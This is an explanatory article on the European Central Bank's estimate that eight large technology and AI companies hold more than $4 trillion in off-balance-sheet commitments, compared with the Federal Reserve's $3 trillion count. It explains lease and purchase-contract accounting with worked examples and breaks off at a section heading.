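# The ECB's estimate of more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at big tech firms

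## The ECB's figure and the accounting terms needed to read it

In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the countries that use the euro, estimated that eight large technology companies had more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments. These are future payments that a company is bound by contract to make but has not yet recorded as liabilities on its balance sheet. The company usually describes the contracts in the notes to its accounts instead. Typical examples are leases on data centres still under construction and orders for chips that a manufacturer has yet to deliver.

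The ECB published the estimate on 18 November in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of risks to the stability of the euro area's financial system. The figure is for the second quarter of 2026, roughly the position at the end of June. The *Fortune* article *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the ECB as saying that the companies' commitments were "well in excess of their outstanding on-balance-sheet liabilities". On 13 November, the US Federal Reserve had published a similar count of more than $3 trillion for a slightly smaller group of companies.

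Five of the ECB's eight companies are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia and Broadcom design chips for those data centres. Anthropic develops AI models and is a customer of several of the others. The total therefore includes commitments by both companies that need computing power and companies that supply it.

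### Why the companies turned to outside finance

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for data centres largely out of operating cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in after it has paid staff, suppliers and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after the company has also paid for buildings and equipment. Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, reports from the Review that free cash flow turned negative at most hyperscalers in 2026 because they spent more on AI infrastructure than their operations earned in cash. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report, the Fed's view is that strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need to issue debt at least until this year. In a January bulletin, BIS (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argued that the size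 of the planned investment would force firms to move from operating cash flow to debt. They also expected a fast-growing role for private credit, loans made by investment funds and insurers rather than by banks or through public bond markets.

Colliander puts the hyperscalers' bond sales in the US market at more than $200 billion so far in 2026, enough to compete with financial companies as the largest issuer. The Federal Reserve uses a wider measure that includes debt tied to advanced computing, whoever issues it. On that measure, companies had issued more than $680 billion in 2026 as of October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Among non-financial companies with good credit ratings, advanced computing accounted for less than 6 per cent of new debt in 2023 and about 31 per cent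 in 2026. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing is now outstanding, but acknowledges that private credit deals make the full amount hard to measure.

### What goes on a balance sheet

A company without enough cash to build a data centre can, instead of borrowing, let someone else build and own it and sign a contract to pay for its use. Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, noted in October that complex off-balance-sheet arrangements, along with long-term debt, were financing a rising share of AI investment. Such a contract stays out of the company's reported debt because of how accountants decide what goes on a balance sheet.

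A balance sheet lists, for a single date, what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). The difference belongs to the shareholders. Liabilities do not include every promise the company has made. Broadly, a company has a liability when it owes something because of a past event, such as receiving a loan, a delivery or the keys to a building. If it has signed a contract and the other side has not yet delivered anything, it usually records nothing, because it does not yet owe the money. Four terms depend on this distinction, and much of the confusion about the $4 trillion comes from using them interchangeably.

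| Term | What has happened | Where a reader finds it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | The company has borrowed money and must repay it with interest | On the balance sheet, among the liabilities | A bond |
| Recorded liability | The company has already received something and still owes for it | On the balance sheet | Any debt; an unpaid invoice for chips; the remaining rent on a data centre already in use |
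| Disclosed commitment | The company has signed a binding contract, but the other side has yet to deliver | In the notes to the accounts | A lease on a data centre under construction |
| Contingent obligation | The company must pay only if some uncertain event occurs | In the notes, and generally on the balance sheet once a payment becomes probable | A guarantee of another company's rent |

Debt is only one kind of liability. When a customer pays Microsoft in advance for a year of software, Microsoft has a liability to that customer until it has provided the service, but no lender is involved. The ECB made a comparison with liabilities, which is not necessarily a comparison with debt.

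Contingent obligations are the hardest to classify because the amount in the notes is often a maximum that the company expects never to pay. Meta, for example, has given a residual value guarantee at its data centre campus in Louisiana. This is a promise to make up the difference, up to a cap, if the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount when its lease ends. *How to Read an AI Headline*, a newsletter piece on the Fed's count (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), points out that Meta judged payments under the guarantee "not probable" in its filing and so recorded no liability. If Meta came to consider payment probable, a liability could appear without a new contract.

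### One data centre, two sets of accounts

Suppose two firms each want a $10 billion data centre. Firm A borrows the money and builds one. Its balance sheet then lists the $10 billion building as an asset and the $10 billion debt as a liability, so a bank or rating agency can see there how much Firm A has borrowed.

Firm B signs a lease with a developer, promising rent of $1 billion a year for fifteen years, starting when the data centre opens. The developer uses the lease to secure a $10 billion loan and builds the data centre. Fifteen payments of $1 billion are enough to repay the loan with interest at about 5.5 per cent, so in this simplified case the rent covers the developer's whole debt. During construction, neither the building nor the loan appears on Firm B's balance sheet, because the loan is the developer's debt and the lease has not started. Firm B discloses the $15 billion of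 future rent in the notes to its accounts, under a lease not yet commenced, which is a signed lease on an asset that the tenant cannot use yet.

In both cases, lenders lend $10 billion for the same building, and repayment depends on a technology company making payments every year, whether or not customers want the computing power. Yet someone who looked only at recorded debt would think Firm B was the safer borrower.

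Firm B's lease stays off its balance sheet only until the data centre opens, because under US lease rules, as Lichtenberg summarises them, a company books a lease as a liability when the asset goes into use. With an order for chips, the buyer records a liability on delivery for whatever it has not yet paid, then clears it by paying the bill. The full value of a five-year supply contract may therefore never appear on the balance sheet at one time.

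Accountants have a sensible reason for treating Firm B this way. If the developer goes bankrupt with the building half finished, Firm B would normally owe no rent, because it never got to use the building. Firm A would still owe its lenders the money it had drawn. Firm A also still owns a building after fifteen years, however dated, while Firm B does not.

### The ECB's argument that the promises are "debt-like"

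The ECB's economists look at arrangements like Firm B's from the lenders' side. Hyperscalers sign contracts to use data centres and chips that belong to someone else, and the owners then borrow from banks, bond investors or private credit funds against the promised payments. The ECB, as quoted by Lichtenberg, calls these commitments "debt-like in economic terms", even though US accounting standards keep them out of the hyperscalers' liabilities. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a box in the Review by six ECB authors, makes this point as part of a longer comparison with the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

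The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, had used the term twelve days earlier in a letter to two members of the European Parliament. Lagarde (2026) wrote that firms in the AI supply chain now rely heavily on external finance, which increasingly includes "debt-like off-balance sheet commitments to lease or purchase AI infrastructure". Her use of the term is broader than the passage about hyperscalers using other people's buildings, because it covers purchases as well as leases.

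How well the label fits depends on the contract. It fits Firm B well because the payments are fixed in size and date, they run for many years, and a lender has relied on them to advance money. If Firm B cannot cancel, it bears most of a borrower's burden, and the main difference is the risk that the developer fails to deliver.

An order for chips is less like debt. It may bind the buyer just as firmly, and the supplier may have borrowed to expand its factory because of it. But the buyer pays around the time it receives something it can use or perhaps resell, so the order is more like a large bill that has not arrived yet. A guarantee of another company's rent is more like an insurance policy that the guarantor has written, since it costs nothing in most years and a great deal in a bad one. Calling all of these "debt-like" is a fair warning that the company may have to pay out cash, but it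 gives little indication of how much or when.

### Off the balance sheet, but in the accounts

Most of the commitments are disclosed, despite the bad reputation of the phrase "off balance sheet" and a headline in the Swedish business publication *Dagens PS*, linked from Colliander's article, that calls them "hidden". Companies listed in the United States describe their large leases, purchase contracts and guarantees in the notes to their accounts, which are audited every year with the rest of the accounts. The ECB worked from the companies' own filings. Cape Fear Advisors came close to the Federal Reserve's smaller total using only the filings of the seven companies concerned.

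Companies break no rule by leaving these amounts off the balance sheet. The ECB attributes their absence to US accounting standards, and a company would depart from those standards if it recorded a lease liability for a data centre it could not yet enter.

In the Review's overview, the ECB describes AI financing as opaque because the companies own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from and lend to one another. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes in the foreword that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from it. An investor can learn from Alphabet's notes roughly how much Alphabet has promised to pay, but it is much harder to learn from them who has lent to the developers on the other side of those contracts, on what terms, or how many of those developers depend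 on a single tenant.

The ECB sentence that Lichtenberg quotes is about "total off-balance-sheet commitments", but *Fortune*'s own summary of the same article describes more than $4 trillion "in AI commitments". *Fortune* makes the same substitution in its headline on the Federal Reserve's count. The two descriptions differ because these companies have varied businesses. Cape Fear Advisors, for instance, find contracts for content as well as for energy and supplies in Alphabet's $707 billion of commitments, and Amazon leases warehouses as well as data centres. AI presumably accounts for most of the $4 trillion, given how quickly the companies are building, but the ECB's figure covers all the off-balance-sheet commitments of the eight companies.

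## How the ECB built its estimate and how the Federal Reserve counted

The ECB presents the $4 trillion as an estimate. Its sentence begins "Big tech firms are estimated to have", as quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *ECB says financial system recalls subprime bubble that sparked 2008 crisis* (2026). The company filings behind the number give amounts in dollars, but US rules do not require a company to report one total of everything it has promised to pay. Whoever calculates the total therefore has to decide which contracts to count, find the amounts in several places and reconcile accounts that end on different dates.

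Lichtenberg names the eight companies and the quarter, and adds that the ECB and the Federal Reserve used different methods. The ECB covers the subject in Section 2.3 of the Review, on AI's need for external finance, and in the box by Puga and her co-authors. Central banks tend to put their definitions in the notes beneath their charts, so the chart notes in those two places probably specify what the ECB counted as a commitment. Some of the rest can be inferred from how US companies report these contracts.

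### Where the amounts appear in company accounts

Companies listed in the United States file a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year, and a longer annual report after the fourth. They disclose their off-balance-sheet commitments in the notes at the back of these reports, usually in three separate places.

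The lease note mostly covers leases that have already started. A sentence or two at the end typically gives the total rent promised under leases that have not yet started, the years in which they will start and how long they will run. For a company building many data centres, that total can be hundreds of billions of dollars.

Companies disclose purchase contracts in the commitments note. Under US rules, they report the fixed or minimum amount of long-term contracts they cannot cancel, so a company that has agreed to buy at least $5 billion of electricity reports $5 billion even if it expects to use more. Companies have some freedom over which shorter-term orders they include and how they group them. Some also give a figure in the management discussion, where executives explain the results.

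Companies may disclose guarantees in a separate note or in one that also covers commitments or joint ventures. The rules require them to disclose the most they could have to pay under the guarantees, with no discount for payments due years ahead.

Suppose Firm B has promised $15 billion of rent on an unfinished data centre, ordered $3 billion of chips and guaranteed $2 billion of a supplier's borrowing. The amounts in its three notes add up to $20 billion, but Firm B expects to pay $18 billion because it expects the supplier to repay its own loan. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only the $20 billion cannot work out how much Firm B expects to pay.

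Quarterly notes are also less detailed than annual ones, because a company can leave out information it gave in its last annual report if nothing important has changed since. A count for a given quarter may therefore use some older figures, especially for smaller contracts.

### Which second quarter?

US companies choose when their financial year ends, and the eight do not all use the same date. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta use the calendar year, so their second quarter ended on 30 June. Microsoft's financial year ended that day, so its figures come from an annual report, which has fuller notes. Oracle's financial year ends on 31 May. Nvidia has a quarter ending in late July, and Broadcom has one ending around the start of August.

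The ECB presumably matched the companies' accounts by calendar date, since using each company's own second quarter would have mixed accounts from as far back as November 2025 with accounts from July 2026. Cape Fear Advisors matched by date when they reconstructed the Federal Reserve's figure, taking each company's accounts nearest to 30 June. Those accounts still span about two months, from Oracle's at the end of May to Broadcom's in August.

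An estimate can miss very large contracts signed within two months after its cutoff date. On 17 August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations at a data centre campus in Ohio. Cape Fear Advisors left this guarantee out of their main total because Nvidia signed it after the last of the accounts they used. They note that the Federal Reserve has not stated whether its staff counted it. A count as of the second quarter normally would not include the guarantee, though a reader in November could easily assume that a new estimate included it.

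### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic filed no ordinary quarterly reports for this period because its shares did not yet trade on a stock exchange. *真的是AI版“次贷危机”？* (马江博说趋势, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the ECB's warning, says the shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, the day after the ECB published. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC that contains its accounts and describes its most important contracts. The ECB's Anthropic figures probably came from that document, judging by the timing and the ECB's use of filings.

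A registration statement also describes important contracts signed after the date of the latest accounts. If the ECB included any of these, the Anthropic part of the total would be more recent than the rest.

Including Anthropic also raises a different problem, because it buys from other companies in the group. Cape Fear Advisors list Amazon and Alphabet as suppliers of its computing power, and Broadcom as another supplier. Suppose Anthropic promises $50 billion to a cloud company, the cloud company promises $20 billion to Nvidia for chips, and Nvidia promises $8 billion to a manufacturer outside the group. Adding up the commitments in the three buyers' notes gives $78 billion, but $70 billion of that would go to other members of the group and only $8 billion to a company outside it.

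The $78 billion figure is still right for some purposes. A lender to Anthropic needs to know that Anthropic has promised $50 billion, whoever receives the money. But calculating how much the eight companies together owe the rest of the world requires subtracting their promises to each other, which is hard for outsiders because filings often do not name the supplier. The ECB's total probably includes these promises, as would any plain sum of the commitments in the notes.

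### The Federal Reserve's count

The Federal Reserve published its figure on 13 November in its *Financial Stability Report*, in a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". None of the five previous editions, going back to 2024, had a section on the subject, according to Lichtenberg. The Fed covered the same companies as the ECB, except Anthropic.

The Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay a minimum amount whether or not it takes delivery. A chart in the report shows both amounts from 2020 to the second quarter of 2026, alongside the companies' debt. Cape Fear Advisors read the last point on the chart as about $1.0 trillion of leases and $2.07 trillion of contracts and guarantees, or about $3.07 trillion altogether. The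 second decimal place is unreliable because these figures were read from a graph.

The contents of the larger category are less clear than its name suggests. Lichtenberg describes it in one place as take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, and in his caption to the Fed's chart as "guarantees and contract commitments". The second description is wider and could include an ordinary order for chips or a promise to cover another company's rent. Cape Fear Advisors added up purchase contracts and guarantees of all kinds and came within about $25 billion of the figure they read off the chart for this category, which suggests the Fed used the wider definition. They also point out that the Fed does not list what its staff included.

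The Fed warned that the amounts are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt on the balance sheet. Fed governor Michael Barr cited the $3 trillion figure in a speech in Milan on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). He described it as the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations and repeated the Fed's warning in a footnote.

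"Nominal" here means undiscounted. "Potential maximum" is close to the wording of the US accounting rule on guarantees, and it suits them because a guarantor pays the full amount only in the worst case. The term is less apt for signed leases, where the company generally expects to pay all the rent once the building opens, and for take-or-pay contracts, where the disclosed amount is normally the minimum. The Fed's total therefore combines maximum, minimum and expected payments.

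The $3 trillion figure is a maximum. Cape Fear Advisors put guarantees for other companies at only about 4 per cent of the total, with the rest in the seven companies' own leases and orders. On that evidence, the companies plan to spend most of the $3 trillion, although over many years. If guarantees made up most of it instead, the likely bill would be far smaller.

Barr also called the obligations "off-balance-sheet liabilities", which is looser than accounting terminology allows. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), he said that these commitments had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt.

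### The two counts side by side

| | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same, without Anthropic |
| Date of the figures | Second quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Total | More than $4 trillion | More than $3 trillion |
| Categories | Leases and purchase contracts (inferred); possibly guarantees | Leases not yet commenced, more than $1 trillion; take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, more than $2 trillion |
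| Treatment | Probably undiscounted (inferred from the way companies report) | Undiscounted; Barr calls the total a potential maximum |
| Comparison with the balance sheet | "Well in excess" of recorded liabilities | "Not directly comparable" with debt |

Subtracting the Fed's total from the ECB's does not establish that Anthropic has $1 trillion of commitments, because each total is reported only as "more than" a given amount. If the ECB's exact total were $4.1 trillion and the Fed's were the $3.07 trillion that Cape Fear Advisors read from the chart, the gap would be just over $1 trillion. If the ECB's were $4.6 trillion, which is also "more than $4 trillion", the gap would be more than $1.5 trillion.

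If the two central banks treated the other seven companies alike, Anthropic's contracts must explain part of the gap between their totals. But the ECB may also have counted types of contract that the Fed left out, or used later accounts for some companies.

Some of the entries marked as inferred in the table are more certain than others. The ECB's total almost certainly includes purchase contracts, because leases alone could not account for it. The Fed found only a little over $1 trillion of leases not yet commenced at seven of the eight companies, so Anthropic, the eighth, would need nearly $3 trillion of them to reach the ECB's total. The ECB's wording also suggests that purchase contracts are included. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service, reports that the Review concentrates on technology companies' agreements with data centre developers and makers of advanced chips, and Lichtenberg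 quotes a passage about contracts to use both data centres and chips.

There is less evidence on whether the ECB counted guarantees. Its word "total" suggests that it meant to include everything, but some analysts would leave guarantees out of a list of commitments because they are promises to pay only under certain conditions. Including them may not change the total much, since Cape Fear Advisors found about $115 billion of guarantees for other companies at the seven companies in the Fed's count, compared with the ECB's total of more than $4 trillion.

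Companies generally report these amounts at face value. Discounting them to present value, which is what the future payments are worth today at a stated interest rate, would require a payment schedule for each contract and a choice of rate. The ECB could have tried this, but it is much more likely that it simply added up the reported amounts.

### Are the commitments "well in excess" of recorded liabilities?

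The ECB compares the commitments with recorded liabilities, which include much more than debt, so its test is harder to meet than a comparison with debt alone. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the debt of the Fed's seven companies had exceeded $800 billion by the second quarter of 2026, but Lichtenberg quotes Barr as saying that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". The accounts conflict on timing, but under either one, $4 trillion is about five times the $800 billion figure. The $4 trillion includes Anthropic and the $800 billion does not, but Anthropic would need more than $3 trillion of debt to bring the total above $4 trillion.

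Total liabilities are harder to estimate, but a count from July gives some indication. Morales (2026), in *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*, describes $1.65 trillion of data centre obligations that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed in the footnotes to their quarterly statements. The headline puts this at 122 per cent of the debt on their balance sheets, which implies recorded debt of about $1.35 trillion.

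The July figure cannot be debt in the Fed's sense, because the Fed's seven companies include all five of these and their combined debt was roughly $800 billion. Although Morales's headline calls it debt, the figure must include other things the companies owe, and it may be close to their total liabilities.

If $1.35 trillion is roughly what the five hyperscalers owed in total, Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic would have to owe more than $2.6 trillion between them for the eight companies' liabilities to reach $4 trillion. That is hard to believe, because it is about twice what the five hyperscalers owe together. The hyperscalers' liabilities have probably grown since the accounts behind the July count, but they would have had to roughly triple to reach $4 trillion on their own. So the ECB's phrase very probably holds for total liabilities too, though by a smaller margin than for debt.

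The size of the margin depends heavily on what each analyst counts. Figures from a November JPMorgan report, cited by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, give a still higher ratio. JPMorgan compared about $4.49 trillion of leases not yet started, purchase commitments and guarantees at leading AI companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, with about $758 billion of recorded long-term debt and lease liabilities.

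| Count | Companies | Commitments | Recorded amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July count, reported by Morales | Five hyperscalers | $1.65 trillion, data centre obligations | About $1.35 trillion, described as debt but probably wider | 1.2 |
| Federal Reserve, November | Seven | More than $3 trillion | Roughly $800 billion of debt | Nearly 4 |
| JPMorgan, November, reported by Xinhua | Leading AI companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | $4.49 trillion | About $758 billion of long-term debt and lease liabilities | Nearly 6 |

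JPMorgan's recorded amount is smaller than the Fed's even though it includes leases as well as debt, so the bank must have used a different group of companies, different dates or a narrower definition of debt. But its figure for commitments is well above the Fed's, although both cover leases, purchases and guarantees. More recent accounts could explain some of the gap, since several of the companies had reported on the quarter to September by the time JPMorgan published.

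Careful work on many of the same companies could therefore produce both a headline that puts hidden commitments at "six times debt" and one that puts them at "122 per cent". The ECB's wording fits a ratio of two as well as a ratio of five. None of these ratios adjusts for timing, although the recorded amounts are largely money already borrowed and much of the off-balance-sheet total is rent and purchases spread over future years.

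## Leases that have been signed but have not started

Leases that have been signed but have not started make up about a third of the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion total, and the ECB's total almost certainly includes them too. A company can sign such a lease years before it records a liability or pays any rent.

### From signature to first rent

Suppose Firm B, the tenant in the earlier example, signs its fifteen-year lease in mid-2026 for a data centre that will open at the start of 2028. The rent is $1 billion a year, due at the end of each year. In the eighteen months before the opening, the developer connects the site to the power grid, puts up the building and installs the cooling equipment. Firm B moves in its servers at handover and pays its first rent at the end of 2028.

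Under the US lease standard, ASC 842, the tenant records the liability on the commencement date, when the landlord makes the building available for use, regardless of when payments start. If the landlord allows six rent-free months while Firm B installs its servers, Firm B still records the liability on the first day of those six months. On a campus with several buildings, the tenant usually records the liability in steps, as the developer hands over each building.

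Until a lease starts, it appears only in the notes to the accounts. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) lists $329.1 billion of such leases, mostly for data centres. They will start between its 2027 and 2033 financial years and run for one to twenty years. The same note has a year-by-year table of payments for leases already running, but not for the $329.1 billion, so an outsider cannot work out when those payments fall due or what they are worth today.

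US rules make an exception if the tenant controls the building during construction, for instance because it has the right to buy the unfinished building from the developer. The tenant then has to record the construction costs as an asset and the developer's funding as a debt, as if it owned the building. A company that wants to keep a project off its balance sheet therefore has a reason to leave control with the developer until the work is finished.

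IFRS 16, the international standard that listed companies in the European Union use for their group accounts, would not normally record the liability any earlier than the US standards the ECB points to. Under both, a lease stays off the balance sheet until the landlord makes the asset available, and tenants must disclose leases they have signed that have not started.

International and US accounting rules differ on leases that become loss-making before they start. Under international rules, a tenant that expects the unavoidable cost of a lease to exceed its benefits must record a provision for the loss at once. US rules have no general equivalent. If demand for AI computing collapsed while the data centres were still under construction, a European tenant might have to report a loss that an American one could report later.

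### Fifteen payments of $1 billion

At the handover, Firm B replaces the $15 billion in its notes with a recorded liability equal to the present value of the payments:

present value = annual payment × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] ÷ r

r is the interest rate and n is the number of payments. At 5.5 per cent, 1.055¹⁵ is 2.2325, and 1 divided by 2.2325 is 0.4479. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.5521, and dividing by 0.055 gives 10.04. Firm B therefore records a liability of $10.04 billion. The first payment, due in a year, accounts for $948 million of this, and the fifteenth for $448 million.

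| Date | Disclosed as a lease not yet commenced | Recorded liability |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026, Firm B signs | $15 billion | None |
| Start of 2028, handover | None | $10.04 billion |
| End of 2028, after the first payment | None | $9.59 billion |
| End of 2037, after the tenth payment | None | $4.27 billion |
| End of 2042, after the last payment | None | None |

During 2028, interest adds $0.55 billion to the liability and the $1 billion payment reduces it. Over the whole lease, interest makes up the $4.96 billion difference between the disclosed and recorded amounts. At the handover, Firm B also records an asset of about $10 billion for its right to use the building, so the new liability does not by itself reduce shareholders' equity.

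A tenant often cannot tell what interest rate its landlord has built into the rent, so it uses the rate it would pay on a similar secured loan. Oracle's annual report for the year to May gives an average rate of 5.7 per cent on its recorded leases (Oracle, 2026). Microsoft's average is 4.5 per cent on its finance leases, the type that most resembles buying on credit. Firm B's lease would be recorded as a liability of $9.9 billion at Oracle's rate and $10.7 billion at Microsoft's. A company that lenders consider riskier therefore records a smaller liability for the same lease.

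US rules also recognise operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting. Both types produce a liability, but a company generally counts only assets under finance leases in its capital spending. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the building's useful life, and many companies set the threshold at 75 per cent. Microsoft raised its estimate of its data centres' useful life from 15 years to 25, effective July 2026. A 15-year lease on a new building now covers 60 per cent of its useful life instead of all of it, which is below that threshold. According to the technology news site BTW Media, the change lowers Microsoft's reported capital spending for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although its underlying investment plans have not changed.

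### What the recorded liability leaves out

The liability covers fixed rent but not payments that depend on how much the tenant uses the building. In a data centre, the largest of these is often electricity. If the landlord buys the power and charges Firm B for the amount it uses, Firm B records the cost only as it uses the power. Rent that rises with inflation is included in the liability at the price level on the day the lease starts. Under US rules, later increases generally become an expense in the year they occur, while under IFRS 16 the tenant recalculates the liability each time the rent changes.

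Renewal options can matter much more. A tenant includes the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, the rating agency Moody's (2026) takes this to mean a certainty of more than 70 per cent. US data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Moody's finds that AI is shortening the first term, with options to renew, because the main equipment in these buildings lasts only four to six years. A tenant that renews will probably also have to refill the building with new chips, which costs much more than the rent, so it can fairly argue that it does not yet know whether it will want to renew.

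Suppose Firm B leased the same building at the same annual rent, but for a first term of four years with options to extend it to fifteen. If renewal were not reasonably certain, Firm B would disclose $4 billion in its notes before the handover instead of $15 billion, and record $3.5 billion at the handover instead of $10.04 billion. It would still pay $15 billion if it stayed for fifteen years, but any count built from company filings would miss the other $11 billion.

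The smaller number would be fair if Firm B could leave after four years at no cost, because it would have promised less. But four years of rent would not repay the developer's $10 billion loan, so the developer and its lenders would want some other assurance. Moody's notes that this is often a residual value guarantee, as at Meta's Louisiana campus, where Meta can extend the initial four-year leases to as many as twenty years. The tenant can record neither the renewal rent nor the guarantee if it judges that renewal is likely but not certain enough to count, and that a payment under the guarantee is not probable.

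For many of the largest new leases, the disclosed amount already covers most of the time the tenant is likely to stay. Oracle's unstarted leases run for 15 to 19 years, and the ones Meta signed in July 2026 run for 18 to 20, according to BTW Media. Oracle rents buildings for longer than some of its customers may want them, and it has warned that the length, renewal terms and pricing of its leases may not match its contracts with customers.

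### How much the companies have signed

Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments, before discounting, at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not started, up from $231 billion a year earlier. The other $307 billion was for leases already running, whose present value was on the companies' balance sheets. *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the whole $969 billion as data centres "yet to be built", but the total includes leases already running and leases for warehouses and offices.

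The $662 billion equalled 113 per cent of the five companies' debt by Moody's measure, which already includes recorded leases. Moody's says the percentage will be lower once the leases start, because it will then count them at present value.

By mid-2026 the amounts were much larger. Murugaboopathy compiled them from company filings for Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

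| Company | Leases not yet commenced, mid-2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1 billion | Terms of 1 to 20 years, starting by mid-2033 |
| Meta | $279.0 billion | Terms of more than 1 year to 30 years, starting by 2036 |
| Oracle | $260 billion | Terms of 15 to 19 years, generally starting by mid-2029 |
| Amazon | $137.2 billion | Amazon also leases warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles |
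| Alphabet | $85.2 billion | Twice the $42.6 billion it reported for September 2025 |

The five companies' leases that have been signed but have not started total $1.09 trillion, nearly four times the roughly $285 billion of lease liabilities on their balance sheets. The ratio is this high partly because the first figure is at face value and the second is at present value. Rating agencies can count such leases before they start. S&P Global Ratings told Reuters that its forecast of Oracle's debt already includes the company's $260 billion.

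Microsoft's total was $92.7 billion a year earlier (Microsoft, 2025), so it grew by $236 billion in twelve months. Over the same period, Microsoft recorded about $29 billion of newly leased assets. Even allowing for discounting, it was signing leases far faster than those leases were starting.

Meta's total was $182.9 billion at the end of March, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts, and rose by $96 billion over the next quarter. In July Meta signed about $68 billion more, which a second-quarter count would not include. In a late-November explainer, *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, Sean (2026) puts the latest total for the five companies at about $1.3 trillion.

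### How a developer borrows against the lease

A developer with an empty site has little to offer a lender until a tenant signs a lease. If Microsoft signs, the developer can offer fifteen years of payments from one of the safest borrowers in the world. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a separate company develops the data centre, funded partly by investors and partly by private credit funds and other institutions. Guarantees from the tenant sometimes help the debt get an investment-grade rating, which marks it as relatively safe.

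In the simplified version of Firm B's lease, the rent exactly covered the payments on a $10 billion loan. A real lender would want a margin. If it required $1.20 of rent for every $1 of loan payments, the developer could afford payments of $833 million a year, which would repay a loan of about $8.4 billion over fifteen years at 5.5 per cent. The developer's investors would have to put up the other $1.6 billion of the building's cost.

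The lender would typically release the money in stages as the work progresses. Once the developer has drawn the full $8.4 billion, interest costs about $38 million a month. No rent comes in until the building opens, so the developer has to find other money to cover each month of delay. The lender depends on the developer to finish the building, and then mainly on the tenant to pay rent.

The tenant's credit rating affects how much the developer can borrow and at what interest rate. In February Moody's rated Microsoft Aaa, its highest rating, and Oracle Baa2, one step above the bottom of investment grade. Oracle has guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, which suggests that the lender in that case wanted more than a signed lease.

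### When a tenant can withdraw

A typical data centre lease sets a delivery date and gives the tenant compensation, often as free rent, if the developer misses it. If the delay continues past a final deadline, the tenant can usually cancel. Whether it can do so may depend on details such as whether a late grid connection extends the deadline. A tenant normally cannot cancel just because it needs less computing power than expected.

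The companies disclose little about these terms in their lease notes. Microsoft says in its latest note that some of the arrangements in its $329.1 billion are "subject to certain contractual conditions being met", a phrase absent from the same passage a year earlier. It does not list the conditions or say how much of the total depends on them. If developers fail to meet them, Microsoft may never owe that part of the total.

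A tenant with a right to cancel may also choose not to use it. While computing power is scarce, a late data centre can be better than none, and a replacement might take even longer. Microsoft has had delays from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that late delivery by these suppliers had held its AI spending below plan, and Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). The spending was postponed, and the report gives no sign that Microsoft cancelled the contracts.

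Lenders have reason to limit the tenant's right to cancel, because a cancellation could leave them with a loan on a half-built data centre and no rent to repay it. They commonly ask the tenant to warn them before cancelling and to give them time to fix the problem, for example by bringing in another developer to finish the work.

Leaving a lease is much harder after the handover. Some of Microsoft's active leases include options to terminate within a year, but a tenant without such an option normally owes rent until the fixed term ends. It can try to sublet the building, although if demand for AI computing has fallen, other companies may be trying to do the same.

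## Contracts to buy chips, power and computing capacity

Purchase contracts are a larger share of the off-balance-sheet commitments than leases. Cape Fear Advisors found $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts at the seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count around mid-2026, compared with $1.14 trillion of leases that had not started. In the filings that give details, most of the money is for hardware. Electricity and rented computing capacity appear to account for much less, although some power contracts run for decades.

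### Why an order is not yet a liability

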